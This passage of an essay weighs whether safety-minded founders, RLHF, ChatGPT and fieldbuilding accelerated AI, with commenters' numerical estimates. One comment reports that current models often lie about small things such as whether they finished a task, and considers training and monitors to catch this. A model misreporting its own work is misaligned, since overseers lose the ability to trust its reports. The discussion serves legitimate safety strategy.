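Kidd blames the safety community for losing people who could start organisations. Kidd argues that it gives researchers higher status, better pay and easier access to advisers than it gives founders, which tempts people who are good at building organisations to leave. The field also has few such people to begin with, because sceptical, cautious people who like theory are more likely than most to worry about AI catastrophe, and less likely to charm investors or release a half-finished product. Kidd admits that the post is largely "hot takes" and that being a founder creates a conflict of interest.

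Kidd's main figures come from MATS. Mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the number of safety researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be about six times as large after eight years (1.25⁸). Kidd wants it to grow 10- to 100-fold in that time, which would take growth of 1.33- to 1.78-fold a year. Somebody would have to start new organisations to employ the additional researchers.

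Far more people want to enter the field than it can take. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. But these rates don't show that founders are leaving for lack of respect. The problem may be fairly mild, since about a tenth of MATS alumni have founded something even though Kidd did little more to encourage them than give a short talk in each programme and invite anyone interested to chat.

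To encourage more people to start organisations, Kidd wants 80,000 Hours to interview founders more often and present founding as a standard career. Kidd says funders should ask specifically for proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they want. Kidd also wants safety researchers' shared offices to hold events for aspiring founders, and training programmes to introduce them to investors. Kidd recommends several incubators that understand AI safety.

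Oliver Habryka thought that encouraging young people to start safety organisations could easily produce more companies like Mechanize. He said the most obvious founders to come out of AI safety were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by those of Mechanize. He expected that the default result would be somebody selling "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" to big labs, and guessed that this would make things worse overall.

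Kidd replied that only two start-ups of this kind, Mechanize and Calaveras, had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that RL environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. This is a good reply, because what founders chose before the market existed is weak evidence of what founders will choose now. The count also gives every organisation equal weight, though a company as valuable to Google as Mechanize could do more to speed up AI than dozens of small nonprofits do to make it safe.

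The two also disagreed about which organisations help. Kidd named seven promising ones that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped launch. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest.

Another commenter defended even the safety-adjacent RL environments, arguing that current models often lie about small things, such as whether they have finished a task, so a monitor that flagged every lie would raise alarms constantly. If training made small lies rare, a developer could treat each one as a warning. Habryka was interested in some environments of this kind but expected most to be ordinary capabilities work under another name, and gave the example of a company that trains a model to navigate Wikipedia and sells this as a way to reduce false answers. A third commenter, who was thinking of founding such a start-up, asked to discuss whether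 any version of it could do real good.

Copying the culture of technology start-ups has a deeper problem. An investor can lose only the money they put in, so backing ten wild ideas makes sense if one of them might return a hundredfold. A commenter called Cleo pointed out that a safety organisation can do as much harm as good, so a collection of wild bets may be bad on average. Kidd thought small organisations would struggle to do much damage when the whole economy is already pushing AI forward, but made an exception for a new frontier lab and wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras might be others.

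Kidd's proposals probably would not have kept Mechanize's founders in the nonprofit world. Besiroglu had already helped found a nonprofit, and few founders in the field have had better support from its donors.

Anthropic's founders needed more capital than donors could have supplied for long. AE Studio advocates for-profit companies partly because they can raise money from investors who would never donate. But one of Kidd's commenters observed that it is very difficult to think of a safety start-up that venture capitalists will fund. Founders who seek venture capital may therefore have to change their ideas to appeal to these investors, who are strongly attracted to more capable AI.

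### Which explanations fit which cases

Early belief in AGI explains most of DeepMind's founding. Its founders wanted to build AGI when there was little money or prestige in it, and Legg already feared it. OpenAI's founders shared the belief, but Musk's rivalry with Google probably mattered about as much. Anthropic's founders shared it too, but they also had the unusual skill of knowing how to build the strongest language models, and they thought they would do it more carefully than OpenAI. Money and convenient belief don't explain well why they left OpenAI, but they more plausibly explain why Anthropic later became so willing to push the frontier forward.

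Mechanize's founders seem to have been less afraid of AI than most of their colleagues for some time. They had the right skills, and the market for RL environments gave them an opportunity in 2025. The evidence that they had long held this view is good for Barnett but weaker for Besiroglu and Erdil, who seem to have said less in public about the risk beforehand. It is therefore harder to rule out that those two changed their minds more recently, or because it was convenient.

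Calaveras could fit almost any of the explanations. Its chief executive worked in safety only briefly, and may have been unable to find a lasting job in the field or, just as plausibly, may have tried safety research and preferred to build things. The skills carried over, and the pay was probably much better.

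## Whether one company or technique changes the pace of AI

A common defence of capabilities work is that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. If this replaceability argument is right, Besiroglu's and Amodei's reasons for starting companies hardly matter to the world, because much the same models would have arrived at nearly the same time without them. The argument also applies to restraint. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But if OpenAI and Google carry on as before, this will delay the frontier by much less than that.

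### When somebody else would have done it

The replaceability argument is most convincing when many people can see that something is worth doing and know how to do it. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, used it to defend that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought others would certainly have developed RLHF eventually, especially as it became more profitable. By developing it early, he and his colleagues could find out where it failed and start on harder alignment problems.

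The usual reply is that a few well-placed people can matter a great deal, especially before there is a market for their work. Oliver Habryka made this argument in the comments, observing that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. He also thought the long wait between GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed that nobody else was about to set one up. He put the wait at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

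Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman is a poor test of replaceability because he worked at the same lab as Christiano and belonged to much the same circle. A team at Google or Meta that had developed RLHF independently would have been much better evidence.

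Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far more than 100%. If ChatGPT gets credit for a large part of the investment in AI, then GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the invention of better model designs surely deserve large parts too. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can properly add up to more than the whole. If a company has two founders and neither would have started it alone, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. This is correct, but it means that adding up such effects can't show how much AI has accelerated.

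### What ChatGPT was worth in weeks

The two then gave numerical guesses for the acceleration, which is unusual in arguments about it. Their exchange took place in early 2023, within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

Habryka thought ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this totally unreasonable at first. He doubted that the product had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, but Habryka meant investment by everybody, including Google's spending on its own projects. He defended the figure in steps:

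- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- It might vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
- About half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, would depend on which products took off.
- ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 per cent of this to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

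Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He even strengthened the argument by correcting its statistics. When many independent causes push investment up or down, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. If 100 causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total typically moves by only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many things can therefore have a $10 billion effect in the same year.

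If progress is proportional to investment, raising investment by 2 to 5 per cent for one year gives 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. Christiano put the effect of a one-year increase at less than a week, presumably because he expected diminishing returns. He thought a lasting increase of the same size might bring AGI forward by 1 to 2 weeks. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

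| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2–5% of the total | 2–5% of the total |
| Acceleration if this is ordinary AI money | 1–2 weeks | Gave no separate figure |
| Multiplier for money aimed at AGI | None | 3–5 |
| Acceleration after the multiplier | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks, starting from Christiano's figure |
| Final estimate, with race and other effects | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

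### Why the estimates differ

The multiplier accounts for much of the gap. Habryka had long guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research brought AGI forward ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. In 2023 "investment in AI" included a lot of money that had little to do with AGI, such as Tesla's spending on self-driving cars, but he expected much of the money that followed ChatGPT to go directly into more general AI.

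That guess fits a multiplier of 3 to 5 only if AGI research was a small part of the total. If a fraction *f* of all AI money went to AGI research, a dollar of it was worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9*f*) times an average AI dollar. The multiplier is 5 when *f* is 11 per cent and 3 when *f* is 26 per cent, but only 1.2 when *f* is 80 per cent. Habryka's number was reasonable for 2023, but it does not apply to the budget of a frontier lab today, which already goes largely to general AI.

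Race effects have to account for most of the rest, about five or six weeks. Many people credited ChatGPT with starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka thought there was a small chance that this had changed the pace of AI enormously. For example, a one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by a year would by itself add about five weeks to the average.

Habryka worried more about a race between AI companies than about AI arriving weeks sooner. He thought the race would bring in more competitors, including two huge companies that he considered less careful than the existing labs, and make AI much harder to regulate. Someone replied that huge companies often welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and that a sudden run of startling products might make the public want regulation. Christiano thought that waking the world up to AI a week earlier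 would do no major harm and was plausibly good. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. He also thought holding progress back would lead to faster and more abrupt change later, when people realised what AI could do.

The estimate for RLHF depends heavily on whether another training method would have worked as well, but the estimates for ChatGPT do not. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would mean the technique sped up AI by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out at the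 latest.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought a 2 to 5 per cent increase in investment forward by 15 weeks, the gain was 15 × 0.02 to 15 × 0.05 weeks, or about two to five days. This is less than Christiano's estimate, so he must have thought ChatGPT had other effects, such as drawing more people into the field.

The participants had one fairly direct comparison of the two methods. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, then used RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But a commenter who had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training.

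Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

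### What happened after the estimates

Weeks later, in February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney in its Bing search engine, and it became notorious for being hostile to users. Habryka had read a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the result was a product nobody could sell. If so, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and a failure. A participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka thought this plausible and offered to bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone.

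Another commenter suggested that RLHF might prevent many of a model's bad answers while doing little to improve its good ones. A company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot cares a great deal about the worst answers, so this would explain why Habryka thought the difference was decisive even though Christiano saw only a modest one in ordinary tests.

Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when Reuters reported that its user base had grown faster than any other on record. Another participant thought his figure for total investment was much too high. This person calculated that if four big technology companies each spent $50 billion a year on AI, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, which was a large part of its workforce. A smaller total would raise the estimate of ChatGPT's impact. If the total was $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would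 be a 10 per cent increase, or five weeks of progress by the simple proportional method, before any multiplier.

Measurements of AI progress can't show who was right. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. The money that ChatGPT attracted may have helped to pay for this, but many other things may have contributed too. The index is also too imprecise to settle the question. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, even 16 weeks of progress is a little over four points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is nearly seven points wide.

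Later events support Habryka's general view that training after the first stage could matter far more than its cost suggested. But the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models mostly uses automatic graders, so its success is hard to credit to RLHF. For ChatGPT's direct effect, Christiano's lower estimate still seems a little more plausible, because GPT-4 would have impressed people anyway. Habryka's estimate is easier to believe if the race between the labs would otherwise have started much later, but nobody can measure that.

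### A seller of RL environments

The same steps give a rough estimate for a company that sells RL environments to frontier labs. Fleet is a good example because The Information has reported its revenue, which grew from $1 million a year to more than $60 million within months.

If three labs each spent the $19 billion that OpenAI is projected to spend on research computing in 2026, the total would be $57 billion, or roughly $60 billion. This total is a guess, since it leaves out salaries and many smaller developers, and the other labs may spend different amounts from OpenAI. On these figures, Fleet's sales are 0.1 per cent of frontier research spending. If progress is proportional to spending, a year of sales corresponds to 0.001 × 365 days, or about 9 hours, of progress.

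Habryka's multiplier does not apply here, because nearly all of this money is already aimed at general AI. But a seller may still need a multiplier, because its tasks determine how a lab uses much more expensive computing power. In 2025 Erdil and colleagues expected labs to be spending a few thousand dollars of computing on each task within a year. If a lab spends $3,000 on computing for a task that cost $1,000, the computing costs three times as much as the task, and for a $300 task it costs ten times as much. Crediting the task with all of that computing would be too generous, so 10 is a reasonable upper limit for the multiplier and 1 is a reasonable lower limit.

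Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the multiplier might be fairly high. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. The main difference is large-scale reinforcement learning, which labs can't do without tasks.

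The labs have plenty of suppliers to choose from, so they might have got some of this work elsewhere. Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) describes one competitor, whose backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc's *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026) describes another, whose investors include Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, so even a large supplier probably provides only a small part of them.

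The labs have also lost a much bigger supplier without obvious harm. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Scale AI sold training data to all the labs and took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several labs largely stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they needed. Frontier models kept improving quickly. The labs may have lost a few weeks without the index detecting it, and much of Scale's work was simpler than a good RL environment. Still, losing Scale did so little visible damage that losing Fleet seems unlikely to do much.

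| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect if progress is proportional to spending | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Multiplier for directing computing power | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Share that nobody would have replaced | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Acceleration from a year of sales | About half an hour | About 5 hours | Nearly 2 days |

New founders entering the business and rival labs spending more could raise these figures. Doubling the high estimate to allow for this gives nearly four days.

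Mechanize's effect is harder to estimate because it has published no sales figures. The $1.5 billion deal it discussed with Google is 2.5 per cent of the same $60 billion, or about nine days of progress. There is less reason to add a multiplier here, since Google was presumably paying for what it expected the staff and technology to achieve. If 5 to 50 per cent of the benefit was irreplaceable, Mechanize accelerated AI by between half a day and five days. Buyers hope to get more than they pay for, so it might be defensible to triple the upper figure to about two weeks.

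Mechanize may be harder to replace than an ordinary supplier, because designing long tests for coding agents takes skill. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes a test Mechanize released in May 2026, which gives an agent 24 hours to write a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console, from scratch. But much of what Mechanize teaches Google's models may only help them match abilities that rival models already have. This would do little to advance the frontier directly, though it could put more pressure on the leading companies.

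A delay of even five days would be remarkable for a company of about 35 people, but it is small compared with what governments, or the labs acting together, could achieve. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs move computing power away from capabilities research. Their example company starts out using 64 per cent of its computing power for this research. They roughly estimate that limiting the share to 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosive rise in AI's abilities by a year. For someone who wants slower AI, agreements among the labs therefore matter much more than any one seller of tasks.

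One such agreement could, however, make the sellers of reinforcement learning (RL) environments more important. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this loss does not reflect RL. If a limit on loss stopped labs from improving pretraining, they would have good reason to spend more on RL, and so to buy more environments.

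### Kaplan's statement and the value of a researcher

An article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt the assumption in all the estimates so far that money buys progress. He wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run.

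This is striking from Kaplan, who became well known for showing that bigger models are predictably better and who knows how much computation Anthropic's training runs used. But he said only "most", and in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's very largest models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that they had.

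If better methods drive progress, a good idea can matter far more than it costs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. Suppose a researcher finds a trick that lets labs get 10 per cent more out of their computing power. At a sixfold improvement a year, the trick is worth

log 1.1 ÷ log 6 = 0.053 years, or about 19 days.

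If labs also quadruple the computing power they use each year, as they did for much of the past decade, the same trick equals about 11 days of total progress. One researcher on a salary of $1 million might find it in a few months, and that salary would be too small to show up in an estimate based on shares of spending. A $60 million supplier of RL environments would have a comparable effect only if it were very hard to replace.

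The researcher is also replaceable, though. If someone else would have found the same technique six months later, the field is 19 days ahead for those six months and then loses most of its lead. If the lab keeps the technique secret, its rivals don't gain the 19 days.

Ideas also cost more than the salaries of the people who think of them. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a simple model of how people and machines combine:

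speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computing power for research)⁰·⁴⁵

In this model, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips makes software progress only 46 per cent faster. If one person leaves a lab of 1,000 equally good researchers, the lab's software progress slows by 0.055 per cent, a loss of about five hours of progress a year. If that person was doing 5 per cent of the lab's useful research, as much as 50 ordinary colleagues, the loss is about ten days a year. The effect on the whole field would be smaller in both cases, because other labs would continue as before and might hire the person.

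So Kaplan's statement greatly affects how important a few exceptional people seem, but barely affects how important a typical researcher seems. It may also not be only about researchers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data, and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. If Kaplan uses it in the same broad sense, some of the gains come from tasks that labs buy from companies like Mechanize.

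AI is also doing more of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to make the company's researchers about ten times as productive to sustain this pace, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Tadepalli thinks METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, because Anthropic probably also bought much more computing power for research. Allowing for this reduces that share from 80 per cent to less than half.

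How much individual researchers matter will depend on how the AI helps. If it makes every researcher ten times as fast, someone who did 5 per cent of the useful work before still does 5 per cent. If it increasingly generates the ideas and runs the experiments itself, even the best researchers will matter less each year. Cotra describes the present as much closer to the first case, as though Anthropic's staff lived ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

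Both sides of the 2023 argument thought the people who built large language models had probably mattered more than RLHF. Christiano said the strongest argument against the safety community's influence was that some of its members had helped train these models. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than ChatGPT had. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Kaplan, worked on GPT-3, and few people elsewhere in 2020 could build such a model and believed it was worth the money. These founders were much harder to replace then than a seller of coding tasks is now. When they left to start Anthropic, they took their knowledge to a second company, while OpenAI kept the model and most of the staff who could build the next one.

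## Whether safety fieldbuilding has sped up AI on balance

Courses, fellowships and grants brought many people into the safety community, and some of them went on to make AI more capable. Fieldbuilding may therefore have brought powerful AI closer. But the size of that speedup doesn't determine whether fieldbuilding did more good than harm. It could have been worthwhile even if it brought AI forward by two years, if nobody would otherwise have prepared for the danger, or a mistake even if it brought AI forward by only a week, if the research it funded was useless.

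### The case for fieldbuilding

Asya Bergal, who works on fieldbuilding grants at Coefficient Giving, published a defence of these grants in 2026. Bergal's team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Bergal thinks many of the people METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could do more good by starting or helping to lead fieldbuilding organisations.

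The main argument is that if a safety researcher spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on safety too, the two will contribute almost twice as much as the researcher would have alone. This works only if careers are fairly easy to influence, and Bergal's best evidence that they are is a survey.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. They listed their top four influences without prompting. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent. Eleven per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. Only six people named MATS, which was still very new.

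Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses in these figures. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through fieldbuilding organisations. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have reminded them of Coefficient Giving's grantees. Their answers mostly describe events from 2020 to 2022.

A bigger problem for anyone worried about acceleration is that the survey measures influence on careers, not on AI progress, and mostly covers people whose careers went the way the funder hoped. If a university group got a student excited about AI and the student then went to train bigger models at OpenAI, the survey probably would not have included them. Fieldbuilding could have produced many such people without lowering the 60 per cent figure.

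Bergal also collected stories from people whose work seemed valuable, and admits to choosing them selectively. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Neel Nanda, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. These stories are good evidence that a fellowship or a conversation can change what someone does for decades.

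Fieldbuilding can also slow AI down by recruiting people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities. If a fellowship recruits someone who was about to join a pretraining team, AI slows down very slightly, even if that person's safety research turns out to be worthless. Recruiting someone from finance doesn't have this effect, because the labs lose nobody. Nobody seems to have counted how many recruits would have gone into capabilities work.

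In an appendix, Bergal says fieldbuilding might misrepresent important ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make things worse, and counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms so far. Bergal's best guess is still that the benefits have been much larger, but the appendix mostly leaves out the arguments on either side. The post therefore gives good evidence that fieldbuilding moves people into the field, but much less that it has been good for the world.

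### Blame for the labs and credit for the movement

On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one reader asked how far fieldbuilding creates pipelines into capabilities work. Another replied with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 more people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered that much better, and thought half was a very pessimistic guess at the share of fellows who go into capabilities.

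The arithmetic is right, but the ratio may not be what matters. In this example 5 per cent more people are making AI more capable, so advanced AI arrives sooner. Some safety work takes a certain number of years however many people do it, because each experiment depends on the last, so a larger safety field with less time could end up less prepared.

A commenter who spoke for MATS suggested that one new safety researcher of middling ability might make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only 10. Since MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by about eight to one, the programme's benefit would be about 800 times its harm on the first figure and 80 times on the second. A single alumnus who started a successful frontier lab might still reverse that result, though almost no error in the career data could.

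One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of efforts to build up the field. If those companies count, the commenter argued, fieldbuilding has "probably been strongly net negative to date", but the commenter wasn't sure that they should count.

Oliver Habryka found the conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The safety community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people now look for ideas about what to do. Habryka thought this could outweigh the acceleration the three labs caused. Another participant added that a world without the movement would face the same dangers with less understanding of them, and would probably not have gained much useful time.

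Habryka is right that the same rule should apply to harms and benefits, but we can still accept some claims and reject others. The safety community's part in Anthropic's founding is much clearer than its part in OpenAI's. In an earlier discussion, one person readily accepted the link to Anthropic but wanted better evidence for OpenAI than that "there were EA events where key players talked". The benefits need the same scrutiny. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio might have become alarmed about AI by about 2023 even without Yudkowsky's writing, and politicians would surely have listened to them.

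The word "fieldbuilding" also covers very different things. DeepMind began long before MATS or most of Bergal's other grantees existed, and its links to the safety community were mostly personal. Even if those links did terrible damage, a course for policy staff in 2026 might do none. Habryka himself thinks some fieldbuilding is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he looks at where a programme sends people. He distrusts programmes that lead mainly to jobs where the incentives favour building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and prefers those that put people in a position to help others understand what is going on.

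### How many years the movement might have cost

In 2023 several LessWrong users estimated how much the whole movement had sped up AI. One, who was very angry about it, put the expected speed-up at around five years. Another had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years, and said it was not obvious that they would give up the whole history of LessWrong, including its description of the alignment problem, to get five years back. A third gave only a 3 per cent chance that the speed-up was more than ten years. Computing power kept getting cheaper, so somebody would have tried large models before long.

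The most careful case for a low figure came from a user who assumed, for the sake of argument, that the movement had started serious work on AGI ten years early. Even then, this user expected it to have brought AGI forward by less than four years. In this user's view, video game sales would still have funded better chips, and an engineer would eventually have noticed that bigger models worked better and persuaded someone rich to pay for one. People starting later would also have had faster hardware from the beginning.

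Starting serious work on AGI later may not delay its arrival by the same amount, because better chips could speed up the work. Suppose AGI takes 15 years from the first serious work. If that work started five years later and went at the same speed, AGI would arrive five years later. If better chips made the work 25 per cent faster, it would take 12 years, and AGI would arrive two years later. If they made it 50 per cent faster, it would take ten years, and AGI would arrive at the same time, but people would have had five fewer years to watch the technology develop. One forum user thought that by drawing attention to language models early, OpenAI might have done more good by giving people an earlier start on preparing than harm by making AGI arrive sooner.

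*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world where nobody ever worried about AGI and the three labs never existed. Companies treat language models as dull office software. The first model with a trillion parameters arrives years later than it would have with safety-minded labs, and a model as big as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million. Then Google, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors put billions into scaling on the hardware of 2027. The models become superhuman and increasingly misaligned before anyone thinks to check for misalignment.

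According to the essay itself, none of this is evidence. But the essay's objection to the usual alternative is fair, because the scenario in which AI arrives later and everyone is just as careful is also speculation.

Ngo is much more suspicious of such reasoning. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo describes how people at the labs justified using resources sooner by saying this would avoid an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would cause a dangerous jump once somebody exploited it. They applied this reasoning to better algorithms, investment and public awareness of what models could do, each time assuming that some other shortage would keep the overall pace down. Ngo prefers the simplest model, which is that doing things earlier lets people do more later.

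This is a strong objection to anyone who uses overhangs to justify their next project, since someone who speeds up every input should expect AI progress as a whole to speed up. It is less useful for judging what has already happened, because late starters can catch up even if the people who say so have a stake in the claim. An estimated speed-up of a year or two is easier to defend than one of five years. By 2017 Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of chips and money. It mostly lacked the belief that making the models enormous would be worthwhile, and a company can come to believe that within a few years.

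### A small part of one field and a large part of another

In the spring of 2021, a few months after he left OpenAI, Paul Christiano gave what is still the standard defence of safety researchers. In *AMA*, an online question session, someone asked him to imagine that a century later his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He replied that even if he spent all his time trying to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the work people would miss out on if AI moved faster.

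Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano is one of 10,000 people advancing AI and one of 100 working on alignment. If he contributes an average person's share to each, he adds 0.01 per cent to capabilities and 1 per cent to alignment. A later commenter applied the same reasoning to the whole field. If capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up AI by less than 10 per cent. Safety researchers would therefore have little reason to stop publishing if doing so halved the pace of safety research.

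The argument fails mainly if alignment work hardly helps, as Christiano himself said, though he thought that in that case there were better reasons not to do it. He also listed several ways his research might do harm, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that alignment methods would significantly hasten dangerous AI, because developers would need them to build useful systems or to profit from them. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. Even on Christiano's own low estimate of what RLHF contributed, that possibility probably belonged higher on the list.

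Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, immediately raised the best objection. She argued that if the safety community is broadly right about AI, it must be right about some important things that most machine-learning researchers have got wrong. People who see where a technology is going can contribute as much as a far larger number who don't. Suppose that in 2015 there were 10,000 AI researchers, that only 200 of them were seriously trying to build general AI, and that 50 of those 200 came from the safety community. Those 50 would be 0.5 per cent of all AI researchers but 25 per cent of those seriously trying to build general AI.

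Barnes still thought Christiano's overall point stood, but given what happened at the labs, her objection seems stronger than either of them allowed. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, says DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and argued for them. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that contributed to Gemini. At OpenAI, several researchers motivated by alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. John Schulman defended that work partly as a way to make models more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

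These cases show that individual researchers can underestimate how much they speed up AI when each considers only the effect of holding back alone. Suppose safety-minded teams at three labs could each release a chatbot, and that if any one team held back, another would release one two months later. Suppose also that if all three held back, it would take another company two years. The teams together would have sped up the release by two years, even though each could truthfully say that holding back would delay it by only two months. Ngo makes the same complaint about ChatGPT, since the "someone else" who would supposedly have released it first was largely other people who also said they were working on alignment.

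Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad, because he says that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. But he is sure that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. He also quotes Irving, who later moved to the British government's AI security institute, as saying that safety work in the labs both makes AI safer and speeds it up. Irving thought the benefits were greater in many cases, but found the arguments hard to live with day to day.

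### Whether the labs were a one-off

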